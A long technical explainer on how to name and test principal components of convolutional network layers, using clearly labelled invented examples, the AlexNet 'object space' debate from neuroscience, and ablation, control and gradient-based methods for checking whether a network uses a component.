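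Mistakes by the judges may have lowered all the results. The researchers estimated that a judge was wrong about 13% of the time. If 100 of 10,000 images contain a concept, a single judge with this error rate would correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark 1,287 others. The researchers used two judges per image and a statistical correction, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

LINE's names look much better when measured by AUC. They averaged 0.95, which means that a generated picture of the named concept activated the neuron more than a control image 95% of the time. But the correlation between the names and the activations across all images was only about 0.05. Both results can hold because pictures of weightlifting, for example, may activate a neuron strongly even if most of the variation in its activation comes from images without any weightlifting.

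The AUC result also depends partly on the image generator. LINE searches for concepts whose generated pictures activate the neuron, and the benchmark tests the names with pictures from the same generator. When LINE used a different generator, its AUC fell but stayed above those of the other methods. Correlations are not comparable between studies. CLIP-Dissect's names for the last block of ResNet-50 had a correlation of 0.19 in the automatic test by Oikarinen and colleagues but only 0.03 in the one by Zaigrajew and colleagues.

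Some scores show only which name in a list fits best. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also generates pictures of each candidate label, but rescales the neuron's average responses so that the label with the lowest average gets 0 and the one with the highest gets 1, even if the neuron barely responds to either.

All these results are for single neurons, mostly in late layers, so the success rate for principal components of a middle layer is unknown. The cheaper systems can still suggest names that a person might miss. Linear Explanations needs about 4 seconds per neuron after the initial processing, so both poles of all 384 conv3 components would take less than an hour. MAIA cost about $65 for 100 neurons of ResNet-50, so the same 768 poles would cost roughly $500 at that rate.

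A researcher could give a system sets of patches from several ranges of scores, in random order, and add its suggestions to the list of other properties that might explain the row. Some of the sets should contain only random patches. If the system confidently names those as well, its names for the components deserve little trust.

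## Testing a name against rival names

To test a name for a component, a researcher has to find or make images for which that name and its rivals lead to different predictions. The rivals come from the list of other properties that changed along the component's row of pictures. For example, if most of a component's top patches show green lawns, the names "grass" and "green" both lead you to expect a high score for another green lawn. Testing more green lawns cannot show which name is better, but testing a dry, yellow lawn might.

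### The grass example

The component in this example and all its scores are made up. Suppose that its top patches in conv3 all show grass. The grass is green, has a fine texture and lies in the lower half of the photograph, so there are four possible names. These eight test images separate them, with scores in standard deviations above or below the mean:

| Test image | Grass | Green | Fine texture | Lower half | Score |
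|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green lawn | yes | yes | yes | yes | 2.6 |
| Same lawn, moved up | yes | yes | yes | no | 2.6 |
| Same lawn, recoloured as straw | yes | no | yes | yes | 2.2 |
| Same lawn, blurred | yes | yes | no | yes | 0.4 |
| Green carpet | no | yes | yes | yes | 2.5 |
| Green painted wall | no | yes | no | yes | 0.3 |
| Grey gravel | no | no | yes | no | 2.1 |
| Clear grey sky | no | no | no | no | −0.1 |

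The second to fifth images each differ from the first in one attribute. Moving the lawn doesn't change the score. Recolouring the lawn lowers the score by 0.4, replacing the grass with carpet lowers it by 0.1, and blurring lowers it by 2.2.

The last three images show whether these differences hold for other materials. The sky scores −0.1. Adding 2.2 for fine texture gives 2.1, the gravel's score, and adding 0.4 for green gives 0.3, the wall's score. Real scores would not add up exactly.

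The researcher should therefore drop "grass" and call the component "fine texture, slightly higher when green". This name fits the scores better than the other names in the table, but "high contrast", which isn't in the table, would fit about as well, because blurring a lawn also lowers its contrast and gravel has more contrast than a grey sky. To tell which of the two fits better, the researcher needs more images, such as broad black and white stripes (high contrast, no fine texture) and a faded photograph of a lawn (fine texture, low contrast).

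Ordinary photographs would have hidden most of this. Imagine a test set of 100 patches: 45 green lawns in the lower half, 45 grey skies in the upper half, and two each of the straw-coloured lawn, blurred lawn, carpet, wall and gravel. With the same scores as before, the correlations between each attribute and the score are:

| Name | 100 ordinary patches | Eight test images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine texture | 1.00 | 0.98 |
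| Lower half | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Grass | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Green | 0.89 | 0.12 |

In this example, position in the lower half of the image has no effect on the score, but the name "lower half" still has a correlation of 0.92 because lawns are usually below skies. A high correlation on ordinary photographs is weak support for a name if nobody has calculated the correlations for its rivals.

We could have ruled out the name "lower half" without any images. If a pattern moves by 16 pixels in AlexNet, the same activation vector appears one position further along in conv3, provided that the receptive field doesn't reach the padding at the border. So a component fitted to single-position vectors can't measure position except near the edges. A moved image is still worth including because it reveals border effects, and because a component fitted to the whole grid at once can measure position.

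A real test would need perhaps 20 different images per row, because a single image might score high for another reason, as the carpet might because of its weave. The network may also respond in unusual ways to blurred and recoloured images, which are unlike those it learned from. Photographs of out-of-focus lawns and lawns in a drought are a good check on the edited versions. A researcher should write down the predictions for each name before computing the scores, because it is easy to decide afterwards that gravel is "grass-like".

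### Ranking new images

The simplest test of a name uses patches from photographs that weren't used to choose the names. The researcher samples patches from the whole range of scores and asks people who haven't seen the scores to rate how well each candidate name fits each patch. If a name is good, patches with higher ratings should have higher scores. Spearman's rank correlation is a suitable measure because it uses only the order of the patches, so equal steps on the rating scale needn't match equal steps in the score.

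Some names are easier to judge as yes or no. For these, the researcher can split the patches into high and low scores and count how often someone using the name puts a patch in the right group. The researcher should calculate this accuracy separately for each group and average the two, which gives the balanced accuracy. If only 5% of patches have high scores, someone who answers "low" every time is right for 95% of them but has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

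When two names tend to apply to the same patches, a partial correlation estimates what one adds to the other. For the ratings g ("grass") and t ("fine texture") and the score s, it is

r(g, s | t) = (r_gs − r_gt r_ts) / √((1 − r_gt²)(1 − r_ts²))

Suppose "grass" correlates with the score at 0.60, "fine texture" at 0.65, and the two ratings with each other at 0.90. The partial correlations with the score are much further apart, at 0.32 for "fine texture" after accounting for grass and 0.05 for "grass" after accounting for texture. With 200 patches the standard error is about 0.07, so there is good evidence that the texture rating helps predict the score beyond what the grass rating predicts, and no evidence of the reverse. The more closely the two ratings correlate, the more this result depends on the few patches where they differ, so it is better to add such patches than to rely on the formula.

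Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, had to use partial correlations even though they had designed their images to make shape and category independent. One set contained 32 grey images, half of animals and half of other things, and each half included both long, bar-like objects and compact ones. When four people arranged these images by similarity of shape and then by similarity of meaning, the two sets of judgements still correlated at 0.48. In a second set, with six categories and nine shapes, the correlation was 0.006. Test images are worth checking with people, because balancing attributes across the images doesn't guarantee that the attributes will look independent.

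They also checked whether simple image statistics could predict the category. They trained a classifier on a coarse description of each image's edges, using only the bar-like objects, and tested it on the compact ones, and vice versa. It correctly identified the category of 37.5% of the images in the first set, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In an equivalent test for shape, the classifier was right for 87.5%.

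Training on one kind of image and testing on another is also a good way to test a component's name. In the grass example, a threshold of 1.45 lies halfway between the green lawn and the green wall. If the component measured grass, the same threshold should separate lawns from other materials when nothing is green. But the straw-coloured lawn and the grey gravel both score well above it.

### Varying one attribute at a time

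Photographs don't allow much control, since nobody can photograph a thousand chairs from 36 angles without also changing the light. Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, used computer graphics instead. They rendered 3D models of 1,261 chairs, 701 sofas, 485 cars, 258 beds and 191 toilets, and varied:

- the object's rotation, position and size
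- the direction of the light
- the colour of the object and of the background
- the 3D model itself, which they call the style.

They gave the images to AlexNet, to Places (the same architecture trained to recognise scenes) and to a VGG network. They recorded pool5, the pooled output of the last convolutional layer, and the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7. Their results therefore cover late layers, but the method would also work for conv3.

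For two factors, such as style and rotation, they rendered every model at every angle and split the centred activations into three parts:

F(style, rotation) = F₁(style) + F₂(rotation) + Δ(style, rotation)

F₁ is the average for one model over all angles, and F₂ is the average for one angle over all models. The residual Δ is the part that depends on the particular combination of model and angle. The three parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance.

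The same calculation works for the scores of one component. Take four made-up patches at the same position in an image:

| | Grey | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 0 | 0 |
| Fine texture | 2 | 3 |

The mean is 1.25 and the total variance is 1.6875. The averages for smooth and textured patches are 0 and 2.5, so texture accounts for a variance of 1.5625, or 92.6% of the total. The averages for grey and green patches are 1 and 1.5, so colour accounts for 0.0625, or 3.7%. The residual is also 3.7%, because green raises the score only when there is texture. A researcher would name this component after texture and mention colour as a qualification.

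Aubry and Russell computed the shares for whole layers. These are the AlexNet figures, averaged over the five kinds of object and over separate experiments with rotation, position and size, which they group together as viewpoint:

| Share of variance | pool5 | fc6 | fc7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | 26.4% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Style | 28.2% | 40.3% | 49.4% |
| Residual | 45.0% | 40.3% | 35.0% |

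Viewpoint became less important and style more important towards the output. The other two networks showed the same trend, which was strongest in VGG, where style's share in fc7 was 56.2% and viewpoint's was 12.3%. The importance of colour depended more on the task the network had learned. In experiments that varied style and background colour, colour's share fell from 17.3% in pool5 to 14.4% in fc7 in AlexNet, but rose from 24.3% to 35.1% in Places. Aubry and Russell suggest that colour is more informative about scene type than about object type.

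The large residual in pool5 is a reason for caution when naming components there. Almost half of the variance came from combinations of viewpoint and style, so their separate effects did not determine where an image lay. Aubry and Russell found the pictures from ordinary PCA on the rendered images hard to interpret because the components mixed viewpoint and style. Viewpoint mattered more for cars, and style mattered more for chairs. In pool5, left-facing cars were close to right-facing cars, but left-facing chairs were far from right-facing chairs. If someone looks at chairs and names a component "direction the object faces", the name might therefore fail completely on cars.

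Aubry and Russell ran PCA on the averages for each factor in AlexNet's pool5 and found that explaining 95% of the variance took about 8 components for viewpoint and about 121 for style. A single component may therefore capture one aspect of style, but not style as a whole.

Each factor's share of the variance depends on how widely it varies. Rotating a car through a full circle changes the activations more than rotating it by 10 degrees, so a narrower range of angles would have given viewpoint a smaller share. The number of samples matters less, because the method averages over them. Another limitation is that a pool5 vector contains the whole grid, so moving an object changes which entries respond to it. In a test with a small black rectangle on white, position accounted for 49.8% of AlexNet's variance in pool5 and the rectangle's proportions for 9.5%. These figures don't apply to vectors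 taken from a single grid position.

Results from rendered objects may also not hold for photographs. Aubry and Russell repeated the analysis on ETH-80, which contains photographs of 80 objects, each from 41 viewpoints. Between pool5 and fc7, the share of rotation fell from 35.4% to 29.5%, and that of style rose from 21.6% to 30.5%. These changes were in the same direction as those for the rendered images, but smaller.

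### Predictions by people

The third kind of test measures whether a component's name helps people predict its scores. Participants see two new patches and choose the one they think scores higher. One group gets only the component's name, another gets only its pictures, and other groups get a rival name.

The test should also include a group that gets neither a name nor pictures. Its members may guess that the patch with more contrast has the higher score, and they will often be right. If they choose correctly 65% of the time, a name that raises accuracy to 68% has added very little.

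For the grass component, the results might look like this (again with made-up numbers):

| What participants know | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% |
| The name "grass" | 66% |
| The name "fine texture" | 85% |
| The pictures | 88% |

The name "fine texture" is almost as useful as the pictures, so it captures most of what people can learn from them. If people had scored 88% with the pictures and only 70% with the best name, they would have seen something in the pictures that the researcher hadn't put into words, and the name would need more work.

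The choice of pairs matters as much as the choice of images did in the grass example. Given a lawn and a clear sky, people will choose the lawn whichever of the four names they have. Pairs are much more informative when different names lead people to different choices. Given the gravel and the blurred lawn, someone who knows the component as "grass" or "green" will choose the lawn, while someone who knows it as "fine texture" will correctly choose the gravel. Some pairs should also come from the middle of the range, for example images scoring half a standard deviation below and above the mean.

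Borowski and colleagues ran the pictures version of this test for single channels, but they did not compare rival names.

### The dispute over object space

Neuroscientists have argued for several years over what to call two principal components of AlexNet's fc6 layer. In *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex*, Bao and colleagues (2020) showed the network 1,224 images, made up of 51 objects from 24 angles each, and ran PCA on the responses of the layer's 4,096 units. The first 50 components explained 85% of the variance. The first seemed to run from stubby to spiky objects, and the second from animate to inanimate ones. Because fc6 is fully connected, it produces one vector for the whole image, so these components describe whole objects rather than patches.

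They then used the two components to map the macaque inferotemporal (IT) cortex, the part of the brain that recognises objects. Some areas of IT cortex respond mainly to faces or bodies. Bao and colleagues report that these areas and two others map the four quadrants of the plane formed by the two AlexNet components, and that this map repeats three times along the cortex.

The claim that "spiky" and "animate" are good names for components of fc6 needs separate evidence from the claim that the brain organises objects by those properties. Either could be true without the other. For example, the brain could have areas for spikiness even if the network's component measured something else.

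#### A rival name for spikiness

Kidder, Quek and Grootswagers (2025) explain in *Mapping object space dimensions* that faces in the original image set appeared only among the stubby animate images, while bodies were mostly among the spiky ones. For animate images, "stubby versus spiky" was therefore nearly the same as its rival, "faces versus bodies".

Coggan and Tong (2023), in *Spikiness and animacy as potential organising principles of human ventral visual cortex*, scanned ten people in a 7-tesla MRI machine while they looked at the same objects, along with ordinary images of faces, bodies and houses. Large parts of the human IT cortex responded to differences in spikiness and animacy. But the scans showed no clear series of complete maps like the macaque's, and the preferences for spikiness and animacy were entangled with preferences for categories. Coggan and Tong still considered spikiness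 a promising principle. Reusing the objects from the macaque study made the results comparable, but those images could not distinguish between the rival names.

Yargholi and Op de Beeck (2023) made images that could. As Kidder and colleagues describe it, the set has 52 grey images in four categories: faces, bodies, manmade objects and natural objects. Each category has six stubby images, six spiky ones and one in between. The measure of spikiness uses the perimeter P and the area A of the object:

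P² / (4πA)

A circle has the value 1, a square 1.27, and a bar five times as long as it is wide 2.29. Cutting the bar into five squares and rearranging them as a plus sign leaves the perimeter and area unchanged, so the value is still 2.29. The measure therefore can't distinguish a long object from one with several short arms, although people would probably call both "spiky" in conversation.

Yargholi and Op de Beeck used these images and found strong evidence of category and animacy in the object-selective areas of the human brain, but only small effects of spikiness. Early visual cortex represented spikiness more strongly. They concluded that category and animacy are the main principles in humans.

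Kidder and colleagues suspected that the scanner was part of the reason, because MRI measures slow changes in blood flow and could miss a brief signal. They recorded the electrical brain activity of 20 people who were shown the 52 images and their silhouettes. Spikiness was detectable earlier than animacy and category, but more briefly. With silhouettes, spikiness became the strongest of the three. The leading dimension of "object space" depended on which version of the images people saw, just as the order of principal components depends on the images used to fit them.

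Later conference abstracts give evidence that the human brain responds to spikiness. *The coding of spiky objects in human occipitotemporal and posterior parietal cortices* reports three areas that prefer spiky objects to stubby ones, even when both are animals, such as a crane and a penguin. It reports no areas that prefer stubby objects. Hu, Chun and Xu (2026), in *Spikiness and inanimacy mediate tool representation in the human occipitotemporal cortex*, also refer to regions that prefer spiky objects regardless of animacy. If these findings are right, the brain responds to spikiness but has no equal and opposite response to stubbiness, and the name "stubby versus spiky" would wrongly imply that it does.

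Even "spiky" may be too vague. *The representation of spiky objects in the human visual cortex* investigated which aspect of shape matters, using animals with different proportions and ceiling fans with 3, 5, 8 or 12 blades. In preliminary results, the areas that prefer spikiness responded more to the fans with 3 and 12 blades than to those with 5 and 8, which a simple count of spikes can't explain.

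The name "animate" also has rivals. *Untangling the Animacy Organization of Occipitotemporal Cortex* found that the human brain's apparently gradual scale of animacy reflects how much an animal looks like a human face or body. A dog would then rank above a beetle because its face looks more human, not because it is more animate.

#### The names in the network

None of these brain recordings can show what the components of fc6 measure. The evidence about the network comes mainly from Bao and colleagues' own checks.

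"Interpreting the principal components of intermediate convolutional layers through visualisation" repeated the PCA with 1,593 other images. Once aligned with the old components, the new ones gave broadly similar pictures, but the second component no longer clearly separated animate from inanimate objects. Instead, it separated curved shapes from rectilinear ones. This is a serious problem for the name "animate". Animals tend to be curved and manufactured objects often have straight edges, so both names may have fit the original 1,224 images equally well. Images of a round vase and a boxy robot dog would test the names better than another hundred images of cats and cupboards.

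Bao and colleagues found silhouettes with extreme scores in each of the four quadrants, even though a silhouette has no eyes, fur or other internal detail. They also found "fake objects" in the face quadrant that didn't look like real faces. So an image doesn't need to contain a face, or the texture of an animal, to reach that quadrant. For the network, this supports a description in terms of shape, but it doesn't show which aspect of shape is responsible.

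When Bao and colleagues placed images from earlier experiments in the same plane, they found a clear gradient from large to small objects. They saw this as an advantage, since two components could explain several earlier findings about the brain. But it also makes the components harder to name, because real-world size is another property that varies across the plane. A component's scores can correlate with size, curvature and animacy at once, and we can't tell from the plane alone which of the three to name it after.

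A researcher could test the first component directly by passing the 52 images of Yargholi and Op de Beeck through AlexNet and computing their scores with the original mean and components. If the component measures spikiness, the spiky images in all four categories should score towards the spiky pole. If it measures "bodies versus faces", spiky faces should score near stubby faces. Aubry and Russell's variance calculation would then divide the variance in the scores into shares for spikiness, category and their combination. Au, Chun and Xu report in *Spiky and Stubby Objects in Human Visual Perception* that Yargholi and Op de Beeck found the distinction between spiky and stubby objects in convolutional networks trained to classify objects. This supports the idea that the networks represent spikiness, but a layer may represent it along directions other than its first component.

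On this evidence, "stubby to spiky" is a reasonable working name for the first component of fc6, at least for images of single objects. "Animate to inanimate" should come with a note that it fits the original 1,224 images but that "curved to rectilinear" fitted better on another set.

The components have remained useful without a settled name. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* still uses the first two components of fc6 to define object space, which only requires them to be a fixed set of coordinates. But the choice of images used to fit the components matters. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* fitted 60 components to fc6 with 1,292 images of objects and 100 of faces. These components explained 80.9% of the variance for objects but only 61.6% for faces.

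A name like "animate" would be less plausible to begin with in a middle layer than in fc6. For every pair of images, Zeman and colleagues calculated how different the activations were in each layer of four networks, then correlated these differences with people's judgements of shape and category. The correlation with shape was usually above the significance threshold from the first layer onwards, while the correlation with category stayed at or below it through most of the layers and rose only in the last few.

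In the final layer of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, the correlations for the set of animals and other things were 0.60 for shape and 0.37 for category. This comparison uses all of a layer's units together, so it could miss a single component that separates animals from objects. But if a component of conv3 appears to separate them, shape and texture are the first rival names to test.

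## Testing whether the network uses the component

A name that fits better than the alternatives describes what a component's score measures, but the network may not use that score for anything. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explanations of what makes a part of a network active from explanations of its effect on later layers. Pictures and names provide only the first kind. For the second, a researcher has to change the component and see what happens to the output.

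### Variance and importance

In the two-channel example, an output computed as A − B depends only on the second component, (1, −1)/√2, although the first, (1, 1)/√2, holds 80% of the variance. For the activation vector (7, 5), the output is 2. Removing the first component changes the vector to (5, 3) and leaves the output at 2, while removing the second changes it to (6, 6) and reduces the output to 0.

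If the output is any weighted sum of the channels, y = wᵀx, its variance splits exactly into one term per component:

Var(y) = Σₖ λₖ (wᵀvₖ)²

Here λₖ is the variance along component k, and wᵀvₖ is the output's sensitivity to it. For the output A − B, the terms are 8 × 0 = 0 and 2 × 2 = 4, so the second component accounts for all of the output's variance. Real cases are usually less extreme. If the output were A − B/2, the terms would be 1 and 2.25, and the first component, which has 80% of the layer's variance, would account for 31% of the output's variance.

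*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) scores single units by the expected damage from replacing a unit's activation with its mean. If the curvature α of the loss is the same for every unit in the layer, this score equals (α/2) × variance, so ranking units by variance is the same as ranking them by damage. The equivalent condition for components fails in the two-channel example, because the output doesn't respond to the first component at all.

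It also seems to fail in language models. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that 2 of 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance after the third block of GPT-2, but that keeping only those two destroys the model's predictions. In Mistral, another language model, the 128 directions with the most variance had only 4% overlap with the 128 that best predicted a later block's output. The paper's explanation is less convincing, because it defines importance as variance times sensitivity and finds sensitivity roughly uniform. That would make importance as concentrated as variance, yet the paper concludes that importance is widely spread.

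Part of the concentration may be specific to GPT-2. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Local Interaction Basis* that the model's activation vectors are unusually large at the first position of a text. Such vectors can inflate the variance along a direction, so the 90% figure shouldn't be assumed to hold for conv3.

Being easy to name doesn't make a component important either. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020), summarising earlier ablation research, notes that units that respond selectively to one class are easy to interpret but not necessarily more important for the task.

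### Removing and shifting a component

Ablation sets a component's score to zero, the sample average, and leaves the rest of the activation vector alone. At position (i, j) of the grid, the edited vector is

x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ − tᵢⱼ v

where tᵢⱼ is the score and v is the component. A shift adds a fixed amount δ to the score instead:

x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ + δ v

The later layers then process the edited grid as usual. A researcher should make the edit on the same side of the ReLU as the values used to fit the components.

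In conv3, it makes sense to ablate a component at all 169 positions, because neighbouring patches share most of their pixels and tend to have similar scores. Removing the component from only one position would leave nearly the same information at the positions next to it. The other components at the same position can't replace the missing one through any weighted sum, because PCA makes the scores of different components uncorrelated across the sample.

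A shift can be applied at every position or only at some. Adding δ to the "fine texture" component at every position gives the later layers a signal of texture in the sky too. Adding it only at the positions that cover an animal is closer to what a photograph could produce. The two edits can have different effects, so a description of the experiment should specify the positions.

Accuracy is a coarse measure of the effect, because it changes only when the top-scoring class changes. The logits, which are the class scores before the network converts them into probabilities, also reveal effects too small to change the prediction. But averaging their changes over all images can hide an effect. If a logit depends linearly on the component, removing a score of +3 and removing a score of −3 change it by opposite amounts, and these changes cancel out in the average. Plotting the change in a logit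 against the component's average score in each image avoids this, as does reporting the two poles separately.

Shifting by several amounts, say from −2 to +2 standard deviations, shows whether the response is steady. But a shift along v also affects anything that later layers read along a direction not perpendicular to v. If they read "eyes" along a unit vector w, shifting the "fur" component by δ changes the eye signal by δ wᵀv. If v and w are 60 degrees apart, the eye signal changes by half of the shift. A change in the "dog" logit would then be poor evidence that the network recognises dogs by their fur.

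Removing a component requires choosing a value to replace its score. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that fixing a unit at its mean activation did more damage than fixing it at zero, and so used zero throughout. Zero is an ordinary value for a channel that is usually inactive, whereas the channel may rarely take its mean value. Zero is not a natural choice in the same way for a component, since setting vᵀx = 0 gives a score of −vᵀμ, which may be far from the average. The mean is a reasonable default, but a result that depends on this choice is fragile. A third option is to give each image the component's scores from another randomly chosen image, which preserves the component's normal range.

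All these edits change one component at a time. Dey and colleagues removed AlexNet's components cumulatively to compare them as a set with single channels. In *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018) replaced the activations of the last three convolutional layers of a small image classifier with approximations built from only k components, and accuracy was good even when k was small. But their main tests used batches of a single class, where PCA finds what varies or recurs among photographs of, for example, ships. Their result doesn't show that any one component matters, or that the first few components would be enough if PCA were fitted to all classes.

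### Controls

Almost any large edit to a middle layer will change the output, so to learn about a particular component, we need to compare the effect of editing it with the effects of other edits of the same size.

A random direction is the easiest control but a weak one. A conv3 component with 5% of the variance has about 19 times the variance of the average direction, so ablating it moves the activation vectors about 4.4 times as far. Ablating the component would therefore probably do more damage even if the later layers were equally sensitive to both directions.

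A direction with equal variance is fairer. The scores of two principal components are uncorrelated, so mixing the components gives any variance between theirs. Suppose the target has a variance of 5 and two other components have variances of 8 and 3. The direction

u = √0.4 v₈ + √0.6 v₃

where v₈ and v₃ are those two components, has a variance of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5. Different pairs give as many control directions as needed. This doesn't work for the first component, which has more variance than any other direction. There, the best available control is to subtract a multiple of another component's score large enough to move the vectors equally far.

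Imagine these results for the "fine texture" component, measured on photographs with a lot of texture (the numbers are made up):

| Direction removed | Change in logits of predicted classes | Change in all other logits |
|---|---|---|
| Fine texture component | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| Equal variance, average of 50 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Random, average of 50 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The component lowers the logits of the predicted classes more than three times as much as a typical direction of equal variance, and it has little effect on the others. The second column matters because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If every logit had fallen by 1.8, the network's predictions would not have changed.

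The researcher has to choose the predicted classes before running the test, because it is easy to think of a reason why any 20 classes should depend on texture. If 20 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are predicted and compared with the 20 whose logits fall most, the expected overlap by chance is 20 × 20/1,000 = 0.4 classes. An overlap of 8 would be impressive, though somewhat less so if the predicted classes are similar dog breeds, whose logits tend to rise and fall together.

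Another way to choose between names for the component is to check which classes are affected when it is removed. If the component measures grass, removing it should mainly lower the scores for "lawn mower" and "croquet ball", but if it measures fine texture, the scores for "wool" and "doormat" should fall as well. This test is weaker than the comparison with edited images, because even if the component measures texture, the network could use it only for lawns and recognise doormats by their shape.

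Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, looked for groups of channels in ResNet-50 that drive the output together. They removed the most heavily weighted channels in the group linked to one class, then compared the accuracy for that class with the accuracy for a randomly chosen control class. For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced the accuracy and left other classes largely unaffected. With groups found from activations alone, they had to remove more channels to get the same result.

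The same experiments show why a strong activation can be misleading. Activations are never negative after the ReLU, but they can still lower an output. Melander and colleagues describe highly active units that lower the output for the class in question. Similarly, a component that scores high on photographs of spiders may be evidence against "black widow", so the prediction should also state whether the component raises or lowers the output.

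### Edits outside the normal range

Ablation can produce a vector that no image produces. In the two-channel example, with mean (4, 4), take the vector (10, 0). Its score on the first component is 1.41, and removing the component gives (9, −1), which is impossible after a ReLU because ReLU outputs are never negative. Setting the −1 to zero gives (9, 0), but the score is then 0.71 instead of 0, so the component is only half removed.

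In a layer with hundreds of channels, subtracting a component after the ReLU produces negative values at almost every position. If 300 of 384 channels are zero at a position, the subtraction changes nearly all of them, and roughly half become negative if the loadings are evenly divided between positive and negative. Each change may be tiny, but the next layer adds up thousands of them. Editing the values before the ReLU avoids these impossible negatives, though the ReLU may then restore part of what the edit removed.

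Even without negative values, the combination may be unnatural. A score of zero is ordinary for the "fine texture" component, but not on a patch whose other 383 coordinates describe a woollen jumper. Such a patch never occurred in training, so the later layers' output could change because the input is strange rather than because texture is missing. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own ablations, but add that the technique is common and seems to work in practice.

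To limit and detect unnatural edits, the researcher can keep all shifted scores between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the real scores and measure the distance from each edited vector to the nearest real one. If that distance is typically 10, while real vectors lie about 4 from their nearest neighbours, the edit has moved the vectors outside their normal range. The equal-variance controls provide a further check, since their edits should be about as unnatural.

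A more natural edit sets the component to a value that fits a specific interpretation. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on a small fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images with six animal and four vehicle classes. One direction seemed to separate animals from vehicles, but the distinction explained only 54% of the variance along it. The remaining variance could have been noise or a second function. They replaced each image's value along this direction with the average for its true group, animal or vehicle, and accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%.

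The improvement supports the name more strongly than a drop in accuracy would, because random damage rarely improves a network. But the edit supplied part of the correct answer, so we would expect some improvement if the network uses the direction as the name suggests. The result doesn't exclude a second, less important function.

### Structure that the network ignores

Apollo Research's 2025 post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that the problem goes beyond single components. According to the post, methods that decompose one layer's activations in isolation, including PCA, are likely to find features of the activations, which help explain how the activations are distributed, instead of features of the model, which the network's own computations use.

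One of its examples is a network with two inputs that always lie on a complicated curve in the data. The network treats the inputs as independent and never uses the curve. The curve still appears in the activations, so a researcher who finds it may think the network has learned it. Photographs contain many such regularities. For example, green and fine texture often occur together because lawns have both, so PCA could return a "green and textured" component even if every later layer uses colour and texture separately.

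In another example, a layer of ten neurons computes x². Each neuron computes ReLU(ax + b) with its own a and b, and the output is a weighted sum of the ten. Only the direction given by the weights affects the output, but PCA does not use the weights. A commenter who tried the example found two dominant components and suggested that they arise because, without the constants b, all positive inputs produce multiples of one activation vector and all negative inputs produce multiples of another. The activations then lie in a single plane, which PCA recovers whatever the output weights are.

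Several replies to the post proposed intervention as a remedy. If changing a feature during the network's computation has the expected effect on the output, the network presumably uses it. One commenter thought removing a feature was more or less enough to show this. The authors answered that removal gives some information about whether a feature has an effect, but that this is not ambitious enough. They asked how anyone would know the correct behaviour after removal, and how the test could distinguish the network's true feature from a direction close to it.

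A component can clearly pass an ablation test while pointing well away from the direction the network uses. Suppose the output depends on one direction, and the activations have the same variance in every direction. Removing a direction at an angle θ to the true one then changes the output by an amount whose variance is cos²θ times the output's variance. At 45 degrees, that is still half the output's variance.

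Other commenters defended features that people can understand, even if the network divides things up differently. They argued that it is useful to know that a layer represents red squares, whether the network treats this as one feature or as "red" plus "square", and that later layers can reveal how the network combines them. The authors replied that the same defence would apply to the raw channels, which also contain all the information. They added that if finding the right features requires looking at later layers, the activations alone are not enough. They agreed that their argument is not conclusive, which is why they put "may be" in the title.

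The objection is right in principle for principal components, as the output A − B already shows. But it is a bigger problem for someone who wants a complete list of the network's own features than for someone testing one named component. An ablation with good controls can show that removing "fine texture" from conv3 affects doormats more than lamps, but not that the network uses fine texture as a unit.

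### Components chosen by their effect on the output

A researcher can include the output in the search for components rather than testing them afterwards, for example by applying PCA to gradients. The gradient of an output with respect to an activation vector measures how much the output would change if each channel rose slightly. The main directions of these gradients over many images, usually computed without centring, are those to which the output is most sensitive. In the x² example, every gradient equals the output weights, so the method finds the right direction immediately.

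Gradients alone have the opposite weakness to PCA, since they can single out a direction along which the activations barely vary. The local interaction basis of Bushnaq and colleagues combines the two:

1. Run PCA on the activations, drop directions with almost no variance, and divide each remaining score by its standard deviation.
2. Compute the gradients of the next layer's features with respect to these rescaled scores.
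3. Find the main directions of the gradients and drop those with almost no effect.

For the output A − B/2, the gradients with respect to the two rescaled scores are 1 and 1.5. With PCA, the output depends on both components, whereas this method finds the one combination that determines the output and drops the other.

The results were mixed. In five small transformers trained on an arithmetic task, the team identified around 14 irrelevant directions in the middle layer with PCA and only 3 with the new basis. In the CIFAR-10 network, PCA spread the difference between animals and vehicles over several components, while the new basis put it into one. But in GPT-2, the new directions were no easier to interpret than principal components. The team did not adapt the method to convolutional networks.

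#### Principal relevant components

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, did test a middle convolutional layer. Their principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) looks for the direction that contributes most to a class's logit. It starts from layer-wise relevance propagation or a similar method, which assigns each channel j a share Rⱼ of the logit. Dividing this share by the channel's activation aⱼ gives a second vector c, with entries cⱼ = Rⱼ/aⱼ for active channels and zero for silent ones. The relevance of a direction u of length 1 is then

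R(u) = (uᵀa)(uᵀc)

The direction with the highest average relevance is the first eigenvector of the average of acᵀ + caᵀ. If c equalled a, this would be PCA without centring.

The most relevant direction can differ from the direction that accounts for the output's variation. Suppose the output is A − B, so the vector c is (1, −1), and the mean activation is (4, 4). The most relevant direction is then channel A alone, with an average relevance of 4, while the second principal component, which accounts for all the variation in the output, has an average relevance of zero. PRCA selects channel A because that channel provides evidence in favour of the class, measured from zero activation.

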